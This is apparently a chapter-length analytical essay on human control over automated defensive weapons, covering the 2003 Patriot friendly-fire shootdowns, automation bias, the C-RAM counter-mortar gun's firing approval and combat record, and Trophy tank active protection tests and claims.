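Trusting Patriot was reasonable up to a point. The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. It also engaged two friendly aircraft, mistaking one for a ballistic missile and the other, a Tornado, for an anti-radiation missile. Nine of its ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were therefore against real ones, while its only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew. An operator with good judgement might have learned to trust ballistic missile warnings more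 than anti-radiation missile warnings, but the crews had been taught to trust the system as a whole.

The number of friendly aircraft also made mistakes likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or more than 4,500 for every ballistic missile engaged. If the computer mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, and the crew fired every time, about half of all shots would be at friendly aircraft. Patriot did much better than that, but a large share of a system's alarms can be false even if it identifies nearly every aircraft correctly.

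In psychology, *automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. It leads people to miss problems the system does not report and to follow its advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task that included monitoring gauges. Half had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions, and half had only the gauges. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed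 the bad advice about 65% of the time.

The participants were students in a laboratory, not soldiers who thought a missile was coming at them. They also had gauges that were always right, which the Patriot crews did not. In the Tornado case, the missing identification reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification. Automation bias may explain why the crew did not look further, but they were not ignoring clear evidence. Automation bias would better explain the F/A-18 shootdown if the Army board was right that there was enough evidence to abort the missile.

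### Would better operators have prevented the shootdowns?

Ding argues that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much. Because Patriot was poor at telling friend from foe, operators had little time or information with which to overrule it. He mainly blames how the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed the software. They fixed the requirements early and tested the system with its users late, when changing the design was difficult and expensive. Testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the problem was neither corrected nor included in operator training.

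An earlier failure supports his case because it involved a software error that quicker operators would not have fixed. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error had grown while the battery's computer ran for a long period without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

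The Defense Science Board also found faults that no crew could have corrected on the spot. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units could not reliably share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board still called for more operator involvement and control, along with changes to software, displays and training.

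Ding's argument is stronger for the F/A-18, where the crews were probably looking at a false track, than for the Tornado. Faster action would not have saved either aircraft, but waiting longer probably would have saved the Tornado. Experienced operators who knew that the anti-radiation criteria were unreliable might have been more willing to wait. Hawley agrees with much of Ding's criticism of the development process, so the two differ mainly on how much difference better training could make.

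People also misidentified targets on their own. Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, destroying its radar but hurting nobody.

### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That would have prevented another automatic launch at a friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request approval. In practice, the restriction sidelined Patriot. It was never tested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

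The Army added oversight to the firing process, upgraded the software and adjusted the displays. It also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and on how to check the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But he found that training was not much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of later software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

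Training and equipment problems also contributed when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Accounts differ on whether Patriot has shot down friendly aircraft again. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot for a loss of American aircraft in 2026, but that anonymous sources quoted by the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

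### The power to stop a shot

In both 2003 shootdowns, somebody could in principle have prevented the launch or aborted the missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but almost everything they could see supported the wrong decision. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director had the authority to keep the launchers on standby, but did not know that making them ready would fire a missile.

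American rules have long required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. Hawley complains that nobody defined the term clearly, and that officials treated the requirement as met if there was "a warm body" at the console. An operator can always prevent wrong shots by blocking every shot, which is roughly what the Air Force did in April 2003. To block only the wrong ones, an operator needs both enough time to check a target and some information about it that does not depend on the computer's classification.

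## Counter-mortar guns on land bases, from Iraq in 2004 to today

In 2004, insurgents in Iraq were firing mortars and rockets into US Army bases from weapons that were easy to move and hide, and soldiers inside had only seconds to take cover. In June the command in Iraq asked for a system that could destroy mortar rounds in flight, according to *C-RAM*, a briefing from the office that ran the resulting programme (Bloodsworth, 2010). The Army confirmed the need in September and held a first trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in November.

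The Army wanted a weapon that already worked, and chose Phalanx, the Navy's close-in gun. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2005) reports that the gun had proved able to hit 155-millimetre artillery shells, and that engineers changed its software to detect objects as small as 82-millimetre mortar bombs. The first gun reached a base in Iraq in May 2005, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)* in the Pentagon testing office's report for 2006. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance gives the summer of 2004, but that was before the trial at Yuma.

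### A ship's gun on a trailer

On land, Phalanx needed its own electricity and cooling, so the manufacturer, Raytheon, put it on a low trailer with generators, a chiller and stabilising jacks. The gun mount was 99.9% the same as the Navy's, according to Martin. The crew could control the gun from several kilometres away through fibre-optic cables. Martin recommended at least two guns per site to cover every direction.

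Even on a trailer, the gun was not easy to move. According to Stabinsky, when one arrived at Forward Operating Base Kalsu in 2008, soldiers placed more than 50 concrete blast walls around the site, built a guard shack, and laid power and fibre-optic lines.

The gun was only one part of C-RAM. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)*, a 2012 handbook entry, lists seven functions, five of which are in the table. The Army built the system mostly from equipment the armed forces already had.

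| Function | Purpose | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Detect and track incoming rounds | Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar and Firefinder radars |
| Warn | Tell people to take cover | Loudspeakers and lights on a wireless network |
| Intercept | Destroy the round in flight | Land-based Phalanx |
| Command and control | Combine the radar data and pass it on | Air defence software known as FAAD C2, and a workstation |
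| Respond | Act against whoever fired | Links to Army and joint command systems |

The other two, "shape" and "protect", broadly mean making it harder to attack the base and limiting the damage where rounds land.

By March 2010 the Army had installed radars and alarms at 15 bases but guns at only three, according to Bloodsworth. C-RAM's first success in combat, in September 2005, did not involve the gun. It supported an attack on two mortar teams in which 11 people died and five were captured. The Phalanx gun first shot down a mortar round in March 2006, which Bloodsworth calls the first combat interception by any Phalanx.

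### One mortar attack, step by step

If insurgents fire a mortar at a base from three kilometres away, the bomb will take at least 25 seconds to arrive, ignoring air resistance. The flight takes this long because mortars fire at steep angles.

A counter-mortar radar picks up the bomb as it climbs. An unpowered bomb follows a predictable curve, so the computer can use a few measurements to extend that curve back to the mortar and forward to the point of impact. An officer who commanded a C-RAM shift in Baghdad said the predicted impact point appeared almost immediately after a rocket's launch (Hiatt, 2010, *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex*).

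The alarm can then sound only in the part of the base under threat. Victory Base Complex, a huge American base around Baghdad's airport, had more than 200 warning towers. Army accounts of the warning time range from about ten seconds (Klevemann, 2008, *C-RAM system protects deployed service members*) down to three to five seconds (Harding, 2010, *Base defense a joint effort*). Klevemann describes software that activates the alarm, but according to Lawrence (2009, *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets*), a private watching the screen at Basra in 2009 sounded it himself.

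Meanwhile, soldiers in an engagement operations centre check the track. They look at where the round will land, since each gun defends a limited area and does not fire at rounds that will land outside it. They also check whether the round's speed and trajectory match those of a known mortar or rocket, and whether any friendly aircraft are in the way.

If the decision is to fire, the gun's own radar tracks the bomb and corrects the aim during the burst, as it does on a ship. The gun fires 75 rounds a second. Army Recognition's *C-RAM Centurion Phalanx* puts a typical engagement at about 300 rounds, or four seconds of fire, so the 1,550-round magazine holds enough for five engagements.

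The ammunition is the biggest difference from the naval gun. A solid metal round that misses a missile at sea falls into the water, but Martin warned that on land it could kill someone. The land gun therefore fires explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air if they miss. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, says they explode at a certain altitude, while Nye (2018), in *How the Army shoots down enemy mortars and rockets*, says they explode after a set distance. Nye's account is more likely, because a 20-millimetre shell has little room for a device that measures altitude.

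### Who gives the order to fire

In the Army's accounts from Iraq, a person approves the shot. The commander of the battery at Victory Base Complex told Hiatt that his soldiers process the tracks, and the "battle captain", the officer in charge of the shift, gives the command to fire if the airspace is clear and the projectile meets set criteria. An armed sailor stood at each gun around the clock, but the crew fired it remotely. Alperin (2009) reports from the same base in *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond* that any incoming mortar round had to be confirmed before the gun would fire. Kenney, writing from the Army's C-RAM training site at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, describes "a human operator certifying the target".

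This is management by consent. All three accounts are by Army journalists, though, who do not explain exactly what the captain does at the console or whether one command can cover a whole salvo. Practice may also have varied in the early years, because the Pentagon's testing office described the crews' tactics in 2006 as "ad hoc" and developed partly in Iraq.

The land-based gun has a fully automatic mode. The autonomous operation that Martin offered in 2007 applied to the trailer version too, so a crew could presumably select it. That option matters for how US policy classifies the weapon, but no crew member in the Army accounts mentions using it.

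Trade publications often describe only what the gun can do. Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM Proves Counter-Drone Role Against Iranian Drone Attack*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, says that C-RAM can "autonomously detect, track, and engage" threats. This accurately describes the equipment but leaves out the battle captain. Crews may have changed their practice since 2012. News reports of the gun firing in Baghdad in 2026 do not specify who, if anyone, approved the shots.

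Germany's MANTIS, built by Rheinmetall, connects 35-millimetre guns to radars and a control post. Its shells release a cloud of small tungsten projectiles just in front of the target, so it relies less on a direct hit than Phalanx does. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance calls it "fully automated" and says that the German Air Force ordered it in 2011. This could mean that MANTIS fires without human approval, or that only the steps before and after approval are automatic, as with C-RAM in Iraq. MANTIS has no public combat record comparable to C-RAM's that might show which is true.

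### Why the Army kept a person in the decision

Aircraft were probably the main reason. Helicopters and transport planes constantly used the bases the guns protected, and a burst aimed at a mortar bomb could hit an aircraft even if the computer had identified the bomb correctly. The Pentagon's testing office said C-RAM was meant to give base commanders the option of destroying incoming rounds "without causing collateral damage or aircraft fratricide". Martin's list of requirements for such a system includes "positive" command and control.

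The gun needed the battle captain's approval to fire, but the software could stop an engagement on its own. In *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008), the programme's director said that the system had automatically aborted some engagements because its rounds might have endangered friendly aircraft. Automatic aborts are much less risky than automatic fire, since the worst result of a mistaken abort is that a mortar round gets through.

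The captain also had better information than the Patriot crews of 2003. An aircraft in level flight looks very different from a bomb fired from the ground on a high arc, so the computer was less likely to confuse the two. The check for friendly aircraft used the wider air picture as well as the bomb's track. A captain could therefore have good reason to refuse a shot even when the computer had classified the target correctly.

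Hiatt reports that crews had between three and 30 seconds to react. For the bomb fired from three kilometres, the crew has ample time. The bomb comes within the gun's effective range of about 1,500 metres ten or eleven seconds before impact. Assuming the radar and computer need three seconds, the crew has about 11 seconds before the gun could usefully open fire. A slower decision would leave less time for shooting, but an interception would still be possible.

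If a crew has only three seconds, however, approving the shot could take all of them and leave the gun no time to fire. Crews probably have so little time when a rocket flies low from nearby or the radar detects it late. The approval step must therefore have prevented some interceptions, unless crews approved those shots almost by reflex.

The Army could accept this drawback more easily than a tank crew could. People on a base could lie down or run to a bunker when the alarm sounded, and most rounds that got through would hit nobody, whereas a grenade that gets through a tank's defences hits the tank. A false alarm also did much less harm than a mistaken shot, although it still made people take cover for no reason. A sergeant told Alperin that his crew studied the tracks constantly to avoid this.

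### Interceptions in Iraq and Afghanistan

C-RAM made its hundredth successful interception in late March 2008, two years after the first, according to Rider. It had also given more than 1,500 local warnings since July 2005. The interceptions equal under 7% of the warnings, but this is a badly misleading measure of the guns' success rate because most bases with alarms had no guns, and the guns ignored rounds that would land outside their defended areas.

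Klevemann reports that tests showed a "60 to 70 percent shoot-down capability". Army Recognition gives 70 to 80% for rockets and mortar rounds fired within the gun's range, but cites no source. Even if Klevemann's figure held in combat, at least one round from most salvos would get through. If the gun has a 60 to 70% chance of stopping each round, and the chances are independent, it would stop every round of a five-round salvo only 8 to 17% of the time.

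These percentages are hard to check. The Pentagon's testing office wrote in 2006 that sensing, warning and intercepting had "proven very effective" in reducing casualties, but gave no numbers. Only one base in Iraq had the gun at that point, so most of the reduction probably came from the alarms. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* reports that Taiwan decided in 2020 not to buy the land-based gun after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation data existed. The Pentagon's answer is odd, because its testing office had praised the Army's "rapid testing" and Bloodsworth says that the Army evaluated every modification before sending it to the field. Perhaps the Army had tested the system's parts and upgrades but never done the full evaluation that a foreign buyer would expect.

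The best-known use in Afghanistan came on the last day of the American withdrawal, 30 August 2021, when attackers fired five rockets at Kabul's airport. Defense Daily reports that C-RAM shot down one, three landed outside the airfield, and the fifth landed inside without harming anyone or disrupting the evacuation. A gun that defends the airfield has no reason to fire at rockets that will miss it, so the fairer count is one out of two, and perhaps better, since a general said that the fifth rocket landed where it had no effect. American troops kept the guns running until the end because taking them apart was slow, then disabled them before leaving.

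### Rockets and drones over Baghdad

The C-RAM guns at the US embassy in Baghdad have been the most visible since 2020. The embassy is in the Green Zone, a fortified district of government buildings and diplomatic missions surrounded by the rest of the city. In July 2021 the embassy's C-RAM shot down an armed drone, a military spokesman confirmed to Stars and Stripes (2021).

The guns fired far more often in 2026. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, Iraqi militias attacked the US embassy in Baghdad repeatedly, and C-RAM was in action almost daily in March, according to Shafaq News' *US Embassy activates C-RAM after drone detected over Baghdad Green Zone* (2026).

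The results were mixed. Early on 17 March, a witness saw C-RAM shoot down two drones while a third struck inside the compound (Nazeh and Rasheed, *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say*, 2026). A security official quoted by AFP counted three drones and four rockets in that attack (*Drone, rocket attack targets US embassy in Baghdad*, 2026). Late that night, air defences failed to stop another drone, a security source told Shafaq News (*Attack targets US Embassy in Baghdad*, 2026). On 28 April, the gun fired at a drone and missed.

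An attack in mid-March may have damaged C-RAM. Shafaq News' *US Embassy attack damages satellite communications system in Baghdad* (2026) cites a security source who said on 14 March that C-RAM had not intercepted a drone that hit a satellite communications system at the embassy. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking organisation, compared a video posted the same day with earlier footage of the gun firing and concluded that the attack had targeted C-RAM and destroyed its radar dome. If the two accounts describe the same strike, somebody may have misidentified the dome that was hit. Army Recognition, citing unnamed officials, credits C-RAM with "consistent effectiveness" at the embassy, which is difficult to reconcile with these reports. Nobody has published a count of attacks and interceptions, so a success rate for 2026 cannot be calculated.

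Problems with detection and aiming are more likely to explain the failures than slow human approval. A small drone can fly low between buildings and change course, whereas the software that predicts a mortar bomb's path relies on the bomb being unable to turn. Slow approval is an unlikely cause because attack drones usually fly much more slowly than rockets, and in the April case Iraqi forces had already tracked the drone before the embassy's gun fired. In August 2025 an Army air defence brigade fired the guns at Fort Bliss, Texas, for the first time in over a decade. CENTCOM's *5-5 ADA (31st ADA BDE) C-RAM Live Fire Exercise* (2025) says the exercise was meant to keep crews proficient against indirect fire and drones.

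Drones were still attacking the Green Zone in late October 2026. *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad* (Mahmoud, 2026) reported that defences had brought one down near the zone on 27 October, and the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026) quoted the embassy as saying it had foiled an attack by two drones. Neither report names the weapon used.

### What falls on the city

None of the accounts from Iraq or Afghanistan describes C-RAM hitting or mistakenly firing at a friendly aircraft. The documented harm comes from what falls to the ground, and it is often unclear who caused it.

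In July 2020 a rocket aimed at the Green Zone hit a house and injured a child. Iraqi officials told AP that the embassy's C-RAM may have tried to intercept it, so it is unclear whether the gun affected where the rocket landed. That December, Iraqi officials said C-RAM had shot down several rockets, and a residential complex and parked cars suffered minor damage (DW, *Rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad*, 2020). Another rocket attack in January 2022 injured two civilians, and two rockets were reportedly intercepted (Crisis Group, 2022).

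On 30 March 2026, debris from an intercepted drone injured at least two people in the Al-Shaljiya neighbourhood. Airwars classes the incident as contested because most of the sources that said who intercepted the drone named Iraqi air defences, but one blamed the embassy's guns.

The self-destructing shells reduce this danger but cannot remove it. Martin claims on one slide that they eliminate collateral damage, but in his conclusion he says only that they reduce it. A shell that explodes in the air still drops fragments, and some shells may fail to explode. At an assumed failure rate of one in a hundred, a 300-round burst would drop three live shells on the city. Shafaq News reports that remnants from a C-RAM drill at the embassy once fell on a hospital in central Baghdad, though they hurt nobody. There was no incoming rocket that day, so the debris could only have come from the embassy's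 own fire.

One gun can protect only a small part of a city. Israel at first rejected the system, then ordered one for evaluation in 2008. According to Defense Update, early plans called for several guns to cover an area the size of Sderot, a small town near Gaza. Taiwan, which had wanted to defend whole airfields, objected that test data was missing and that the gun could protect only a point.

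## Tank active protection: Trophy and other systems, 2009 to 2026

A tank crew, unlike soldiers on a base, cannot run for cover or approve an interception in time. Trophy, which the Israeli company Rafael Advanced Defense Systems makes for tanks and other armoured vehicles, therefore fires automatically. According to *Trophy Active Protective System* (2018), a Marine Corps Gazette article by a US Marine tank adviser, the system's sensors identify an incoming anti-tank weapon and its launchers respond without any input from the crew. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2016) counts such vehicle defences among the weapons already in use that select and attack targets without human intervention.

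### How Trophy decides to fire

Four radar antennas around the turret cover every direction. When they detect a threat, the system turns one of its two launchers towards it (Lappin, *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*). The launcher carries a flat plate backed by explosive. The explosion turns the plate into many small, fast metal projectiles that spread like a shotgun blast (Dean, *Active protection systems*). They are meant to wreck the munition or set off its warhead early, possibly 10 metres or more from the vehicle. A mechanical arm then loads a fresh plate. The tank's armour still has to stop any debris from the munition that hits it.

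Between detection and launch, the computer has to classify the object and predict its path. SIPRI reports that active protection systems classify threats by speed and trajectory, much as close-in naval guns do. If the predicted path misses the vehicle, Trophy does not fire.

That prediction has to be quite precise. If a grenade is fired from 100 metres away at a tank four metres wide, a path to the middle of the tank and one that passes a metre clear of its side differ by less than two degrees. The grenade can hit the tank if the computer wrongly predicts a miss, and Trophy fires unnecessarily if it wrongly predicts a hit.

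Dean says that Trophy ignores munitions that will miss the tank, to save ammunition. A tank carries a limited number of plates, and a launcher has to reload after each one. The rule also protects people nearby, because every launch throws metal outwards from the tank. Firing at a grenade that was going to miss would endanger them without protecting anyone inside. But Trophy will also ignore a grenade that misses the tank and hits the infantry beside it or the next vehicle. Dean notes that developers are looking at ways to protect neighbouring vehicles too.

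The counter-mortar guns in Iraq followed the same rule, but an officer gave the order to fire, whereas a tank's system fires on the computer's prediction alone.

### What the crew controls, and what it learns

The crew can override Trophy or shut it down, according to SIPRI, though not quickly enough to stop it from firing at an incoming grenade. Trophy can also be mounted on uncrewed vehicles, where published details suggest that it shuts down if the remote operator loses contact. Someone would therefore always be able to turn it off while it is running, but the vehicle would be unprotected whenever the radio link failed.

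It is less clear whether a commander can put one side of the tank on standby while leaving the rest protected. During American trials in 2017, the Army let Rafael set "exclusion zones", according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. The office does not explain whether these were sectors in which Trophy would not fire or limits on the tests.

An alarm alerts the crew to an attack. *Trophy Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2019), a datasheet from Rafael's American partner Leonardo DRS, says the system reports the type of threat and where it came from. It sends this information to the crew and to the vehicle's battle management system, a computer network that shares positions and targets between units. Dean adds that other vehicles on the network can then attack the firing position.

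Trophy intercepts munitions, but the crew can use its estimate of the firing position to shoot back at people. That estimate does not show who else is in the building. Deciding whether to return fire may therefore be harder than the decision Trophy automates, and the estimate may encourage the crew to decide quickly.

The first combat interception, in 2011, shows how little a crew may know at the time. In JNS's *We're supposed to be dead*, a Rafael manager named Lurie says the soldiers heard an alert but did not understand what had happened. They told each other that they had been fired on and should be dead. This is a company's account of its own success, but a system that acts before anyone can react would likely confuse its crew.

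### The record in Gaza and Lebanon

Israel first fielded Trophy on Merkava Mk 4 tanks in 2009, according to Marine Corps Gazette and Dean. Lappin dates its service from 2011, perhaps because it first worked in combat that year.

During the 2014 Gaza war, Hamas teams repeatedly fired several kinds of anti-tank weapon at Merkavas. According to Marine Corps Gazette, Israeli forces reported no casualties in these engagements. SIPRI reports that Israel said it lost far fewer armoured vehicles than in its 2006 war in Lebanon, and credits Trophy. Trophy probably did help, but the enemy, the terrain and Israeli tactics also differed between the two wars, so the comparison cannot show how much it helped.

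The main claim about the war since October 2023 is the Israeli military's estimate that Trophy intercepted thousands of Kornet missiles and rocket-propelled grenades, at a rate of about 85% (Greenberg, 2026, *New Trophy deal expands defensive suite's Leopard 2 A8 tank user base*). The estimate covers the whole war and does not separate Gaza from Lebanon.

If the 85% refers to all the munitions that Trophy should have stopped, even 2,000 interceptions would mean that about 350 others got through, though some of those may have failed to penetrate the armour. The calculation used for the counter-mortar guns gives Trophy only a 44% chance of stopping all of five shots. A tank with Trophy is still far better protected than one with no such defence.

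An outsider would find the estimate hard to check, because it depends on how many munitions were fired at the military's tanks, which of them were on course to hit, and whether Trophy was switched on and working. The army that operates the system has the best access to this information, but it also has an interest in the result, since Rafael uses Trophy's combat record to sell it abroad. Video provides some evidence from outside the army. The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones* cites footage of fighting in Khan Yunis in December 2023 that shows the system in action. Clips like this show that Trophy can work in combat, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people choose which ones to publish.

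The estimate also leaves out false firings, which matter a great deal for a weapon that fires without approval. The Hungarian report *Új védelmi rendszert kapnak a Leopard tankok* (hirado.hu, 2026) gives Rafael's figure of more than two million operating hours in combat and training. Two thousand interceptions in that time would be one per thousand hours, so Trophy spends nearly all its time with nothing to shoot at. If it fired by mistake only once in 10,000 hours (an illustrative rate), there would have been about 200 false firings. The real number could be much lower, but the interception rate doesn't measure it.

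Trophy also had a known gap overhead because its coverage at steep angles was limited. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to drop munitions onto Merkavas from above. The War Zone says it is unclear whether the tanks' Trophy systems were operating at the time. In a surprise attack, whether a system is on may depend on a decision made hours earlier by someone who did not expect an attack.

Lappin reports that in Lebanon Hezbollah has used the Almas, an Iranian copy of an Israeli missile that climbs and then dives onto a vehicle's thin roof armour.

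### What the Americans found when they tested it

In August 2016, US officials still thought active protection had "developmental and safety challenges" to overcome before it was ready for the battlefield, according to a report to Congress quoted by Aftergood (2016). Less than two months later, the US Army ordered that systems already on the market be bought quickly for its vehicles in Europe. It chose Trophy for the Abrams tank, Iron Fist for the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and Iron Curtain for the Stryker, a lighter wheeled carrier.

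The Army and Marines put Trophy through 46 live-fire tests in Alabama between April and July 2017. The project manager later said he had tried to kill an Abrams with anti-tank missiles "48 times and failed" (We Are The Mighty, *Trophy APS is like a mini Iron Dome for vehicles*).

DOT&E's account is much more cautious. Trophy intercepted two of the three classes of threat, in simple scenarios and easy conditions. Most of the tests used a bare hull and turret rather than a working tank. The basic tests were meant to demonstrate what Rafael claimed Trophy could do, and if the company did not expect an interception to succeed, the Army changed the test or dropped it. The Army also postponed tests in rain and in urban surroundings. The office concluded that the results from this round were probably optimistic.

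These criticisms make the project manager's remark much less impressive, though they do not contradict it. A high score means little if the manufacturer can get tests dropped because it expects to fail them. The Army replied, in Defense Daily's *Army's vehicle missile shields hold pending better testing*, that using a test tank reduced risk and that it was committed to the most realistic testing that time and money allowed.

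Later tests were better. According to DOT&E's report for 2019, the Army trained its own people to operate Trophy without the contractor's help, and ran 62 more live-fire tests with the Marines, some in rain or near concrete walls. In 2022 the Army fired at a fully working version of the newest Abrams in 39 tests, some with gunfire, other vehicles nearby or the turret turning. DOT&E reports in *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* that Trophy intercepted "most" of the threats in basic range conditions, and that the tank's armour gave the crew adequate protection from the debris.

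This is the best independent evidence that Trophy works, because the office had no system to sell and approved the test plans in advance. But the detailed results are classified, so "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, and the public summary mentions "deficiencies" without describing them. The evidence is therefore too vague to confirm or contradict the Israeli figure of 85%.

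Trophy also made the tank harder to use. Dean gives the system's weight as 820 kilograms. The testing office's figures for the weight added to an Abrams are higher, between 2.3 and 3.9 tonnes in different years, presumably because the installation needs more than the system itself. In the first user trial, the extra weight unbalanced the turret so much that the crew could not turn it by hand on slopes steeper than five degrees. Changes to the installation reduced the problem enough for combat use.

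By January 2021, the Army had received enough sets for four brigades, or about 400 tanks. Defense News' *Uncertain fate for active protection on Army's combat vehicles* (2023) quotes the general in charge of ground combat systems, who was "very happy" with Trophy's performance but found it a burden to install and maintain. According to hirado.hu, American units usually leave the sets off in peacetime and keep them for war.

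### The danger to people outside

Trophy's interceptions can injure people near the tank because its projectiles fly outwards and the warhead they hit may explode in the air. Some of this risk exists without Trophy, since a grenade that explodes against a tank also endangers soldiers standing beside it. But an interception adds the danger from the projectiles and moves the explosion away from the armour, towards where those soldiers may be.

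The US Army measured this risk in seven of the 2017 tests by collecting fragments from interceptions of live munitions to assess how they might injure soldiers on foot. In its public report, DOT&E told the Army to keep the risk of such collateral effects "firmly in mind" when deciding whether to field any of these systems, but it did not give the test results. Without them, nobody outside the military can say how far from a tank a soldier must stand to be safe.

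Tactics are also poorly documented. An article in Marine Corps Gazette warned that the Marines might have to change how their tanks and infantry work together to avoid killing their own troops, but said that the Israelis had not needed to. The article argues for acquiring the system and offers no evidence for this claim. If true, it would be reassuring, since Israel has by far the most experience with Trophy.

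The Army had a chance to study the question in late 2018, when a platoon of Trophy-equipped tanks fought a mock battle at Fort Bliss, Texas. But it had no way to simulate the casualties that Trophy would cause or prevent, and DOT&E found that this made it harder for the platoon to work out tactics. The Army had already decided to equip four brigades with Trophy and had no plans to develop such a simulation.

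Senior sergeants who tried out Iron Fist on the Bradley in September 2022 suggested that the vehicle's commander should be able to select protection zones and put them on standby while troops get in and out. The commander could then protect soldiers at the rear door without leaving the whole vehicle defenceless, but would have to remember, under fire, to put the zone on standby and switch it back on.

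SIPRI notes a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014. This is weak evidence, because in a heavily shelled neighbourhood it would often be impossible to tell whether a wound came from a Trophy projectile, the intercepted warhead or something else. Civilians are also less likely than soldiers to know that a passing tank might fire in any direction without warning.

### Why Strykers and Bradleys were harder

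Iron Curtain, made by the American company Artis, fires its countermeasure up or down when the munition is only centimetres from the vehicle. According to Dean, this reduces the risk to people nearby, and the system is designed to make the warhead burn rather than explode.

DOT&E's report for 2018 found that Iron Curtain regularly damaged the Stryker's basic armour, or let debris damage it, even when the interception succeeded. The system also had trouble in low light and simulated rain. The Army dropped it in August 2018, then tested a lighter version of Trophy and a German system from Rheinmetall, but chose neither. In 2023 it tested Rheinmetall's newer StrikeShield. In October of that year the results were still being analysed, and the Stryker had no active protection system.

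StrikeShield also works close to the vehicle, with a directed blast. Rheinmetall claims that it reacts in 560 microseconds. In that time, a rocket-propelled grenade at top speed travels about 16 centimetres. Interception at such short range requires full automation, so a designer who uses it to reduce the danger to bystanders cannot also give the crew more time to decide.

Iron Fist, the Israeli company Elbit's system for the Bradley, uses radar and infrared sensors and launches a small grenade that explodes near the incoming munition to destroy or deflect it. In the first American tests, in 2018, it stopped only about half of the threats. Some of its grenades failed to explode, and the launcher sometimes lost power.

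After a redesign, Iron Fist stopped 70% of incoming threats in 2022 tests, according to the Bradley's product manager in Defense News' *With issues resolved, Bradley to get Iron Fist protection system* (2023). He said the new tests were also harder, with buildings and other vehicles nearby. Dunn, writing for the Army in *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems* (2023), also reported significant improvement.

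The testing office agreed that Iron Fist had improved but declined to assess its effectiveness. The contractor changed the software and calibration so often during the tests that the Army did not really test one fixed system. The 70% figure is therefore an average over several versions, and the final version could be better or worse. The Bradley also needs cleaner interceptions than the Abrams, because debris that a tank can withstand might penetrate the Bradley's thinner armour.

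The Army planned to put Iron Fist on one brigade's 138 Bradleys, but in October 2023 it had no money set aside for production. The testing office expected a decision in the 2026 fiscal year, if funding was available. Dean lists the Netherlands and the Czech Republic among the countries that chose Iron Fist for their CV90 infantry fighting vehicles, and Israel has selected it for its Eitan.

### European orders

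European armies have mostly chosen Trophy for their tanks. Rafael and its partners first tested it on a German Leopard 2 in 2021, and it is now standard on the newest model, the Leopard 2A8. Germany ordered 123 sets for its 2A8s, according to Shephard Media's *Active protection systems*, an article sponsored by Rafael. Norway also chose Trophy. In January 2026, Rafael announced a €300 million contract to equip the 2A8s of Lithuania, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Croatia, Greenberg reports.

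The British Army announced in 2021 that it would put Trophy on its Challenger 3 tanks, with deliveries between 2027 and 2030. According to hirado.hu, only part of the fleet is expected to carry it.

Shephard Media attributes growing demand to proven combat performance rather than trials, a claim that favors its sponsor. But the war in Ukraine gave armies good reason to want such protection, whatever they thought of Israel's figures. The orders show that several governments judged Trophy worth buying. Those governments may have seen classified test results, but their orders are not independent evidence of how well it works.

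### Drones and attacks from above

Rafael designed Trophy mainly to stop missiles, rockets and grenades fired from the ground. After the drone attacks of October 2023, Israeli units fitted metal cages over their turrets as a stopgap. In October 2024, Rafael announced that an upgraded Trophy could also stop drones and missiles diving from above. The company's video showed the system destroying a target drone but did not establish how reliably it could do so. Rafael would not say how the upgrade worked or when it had first introduced it.

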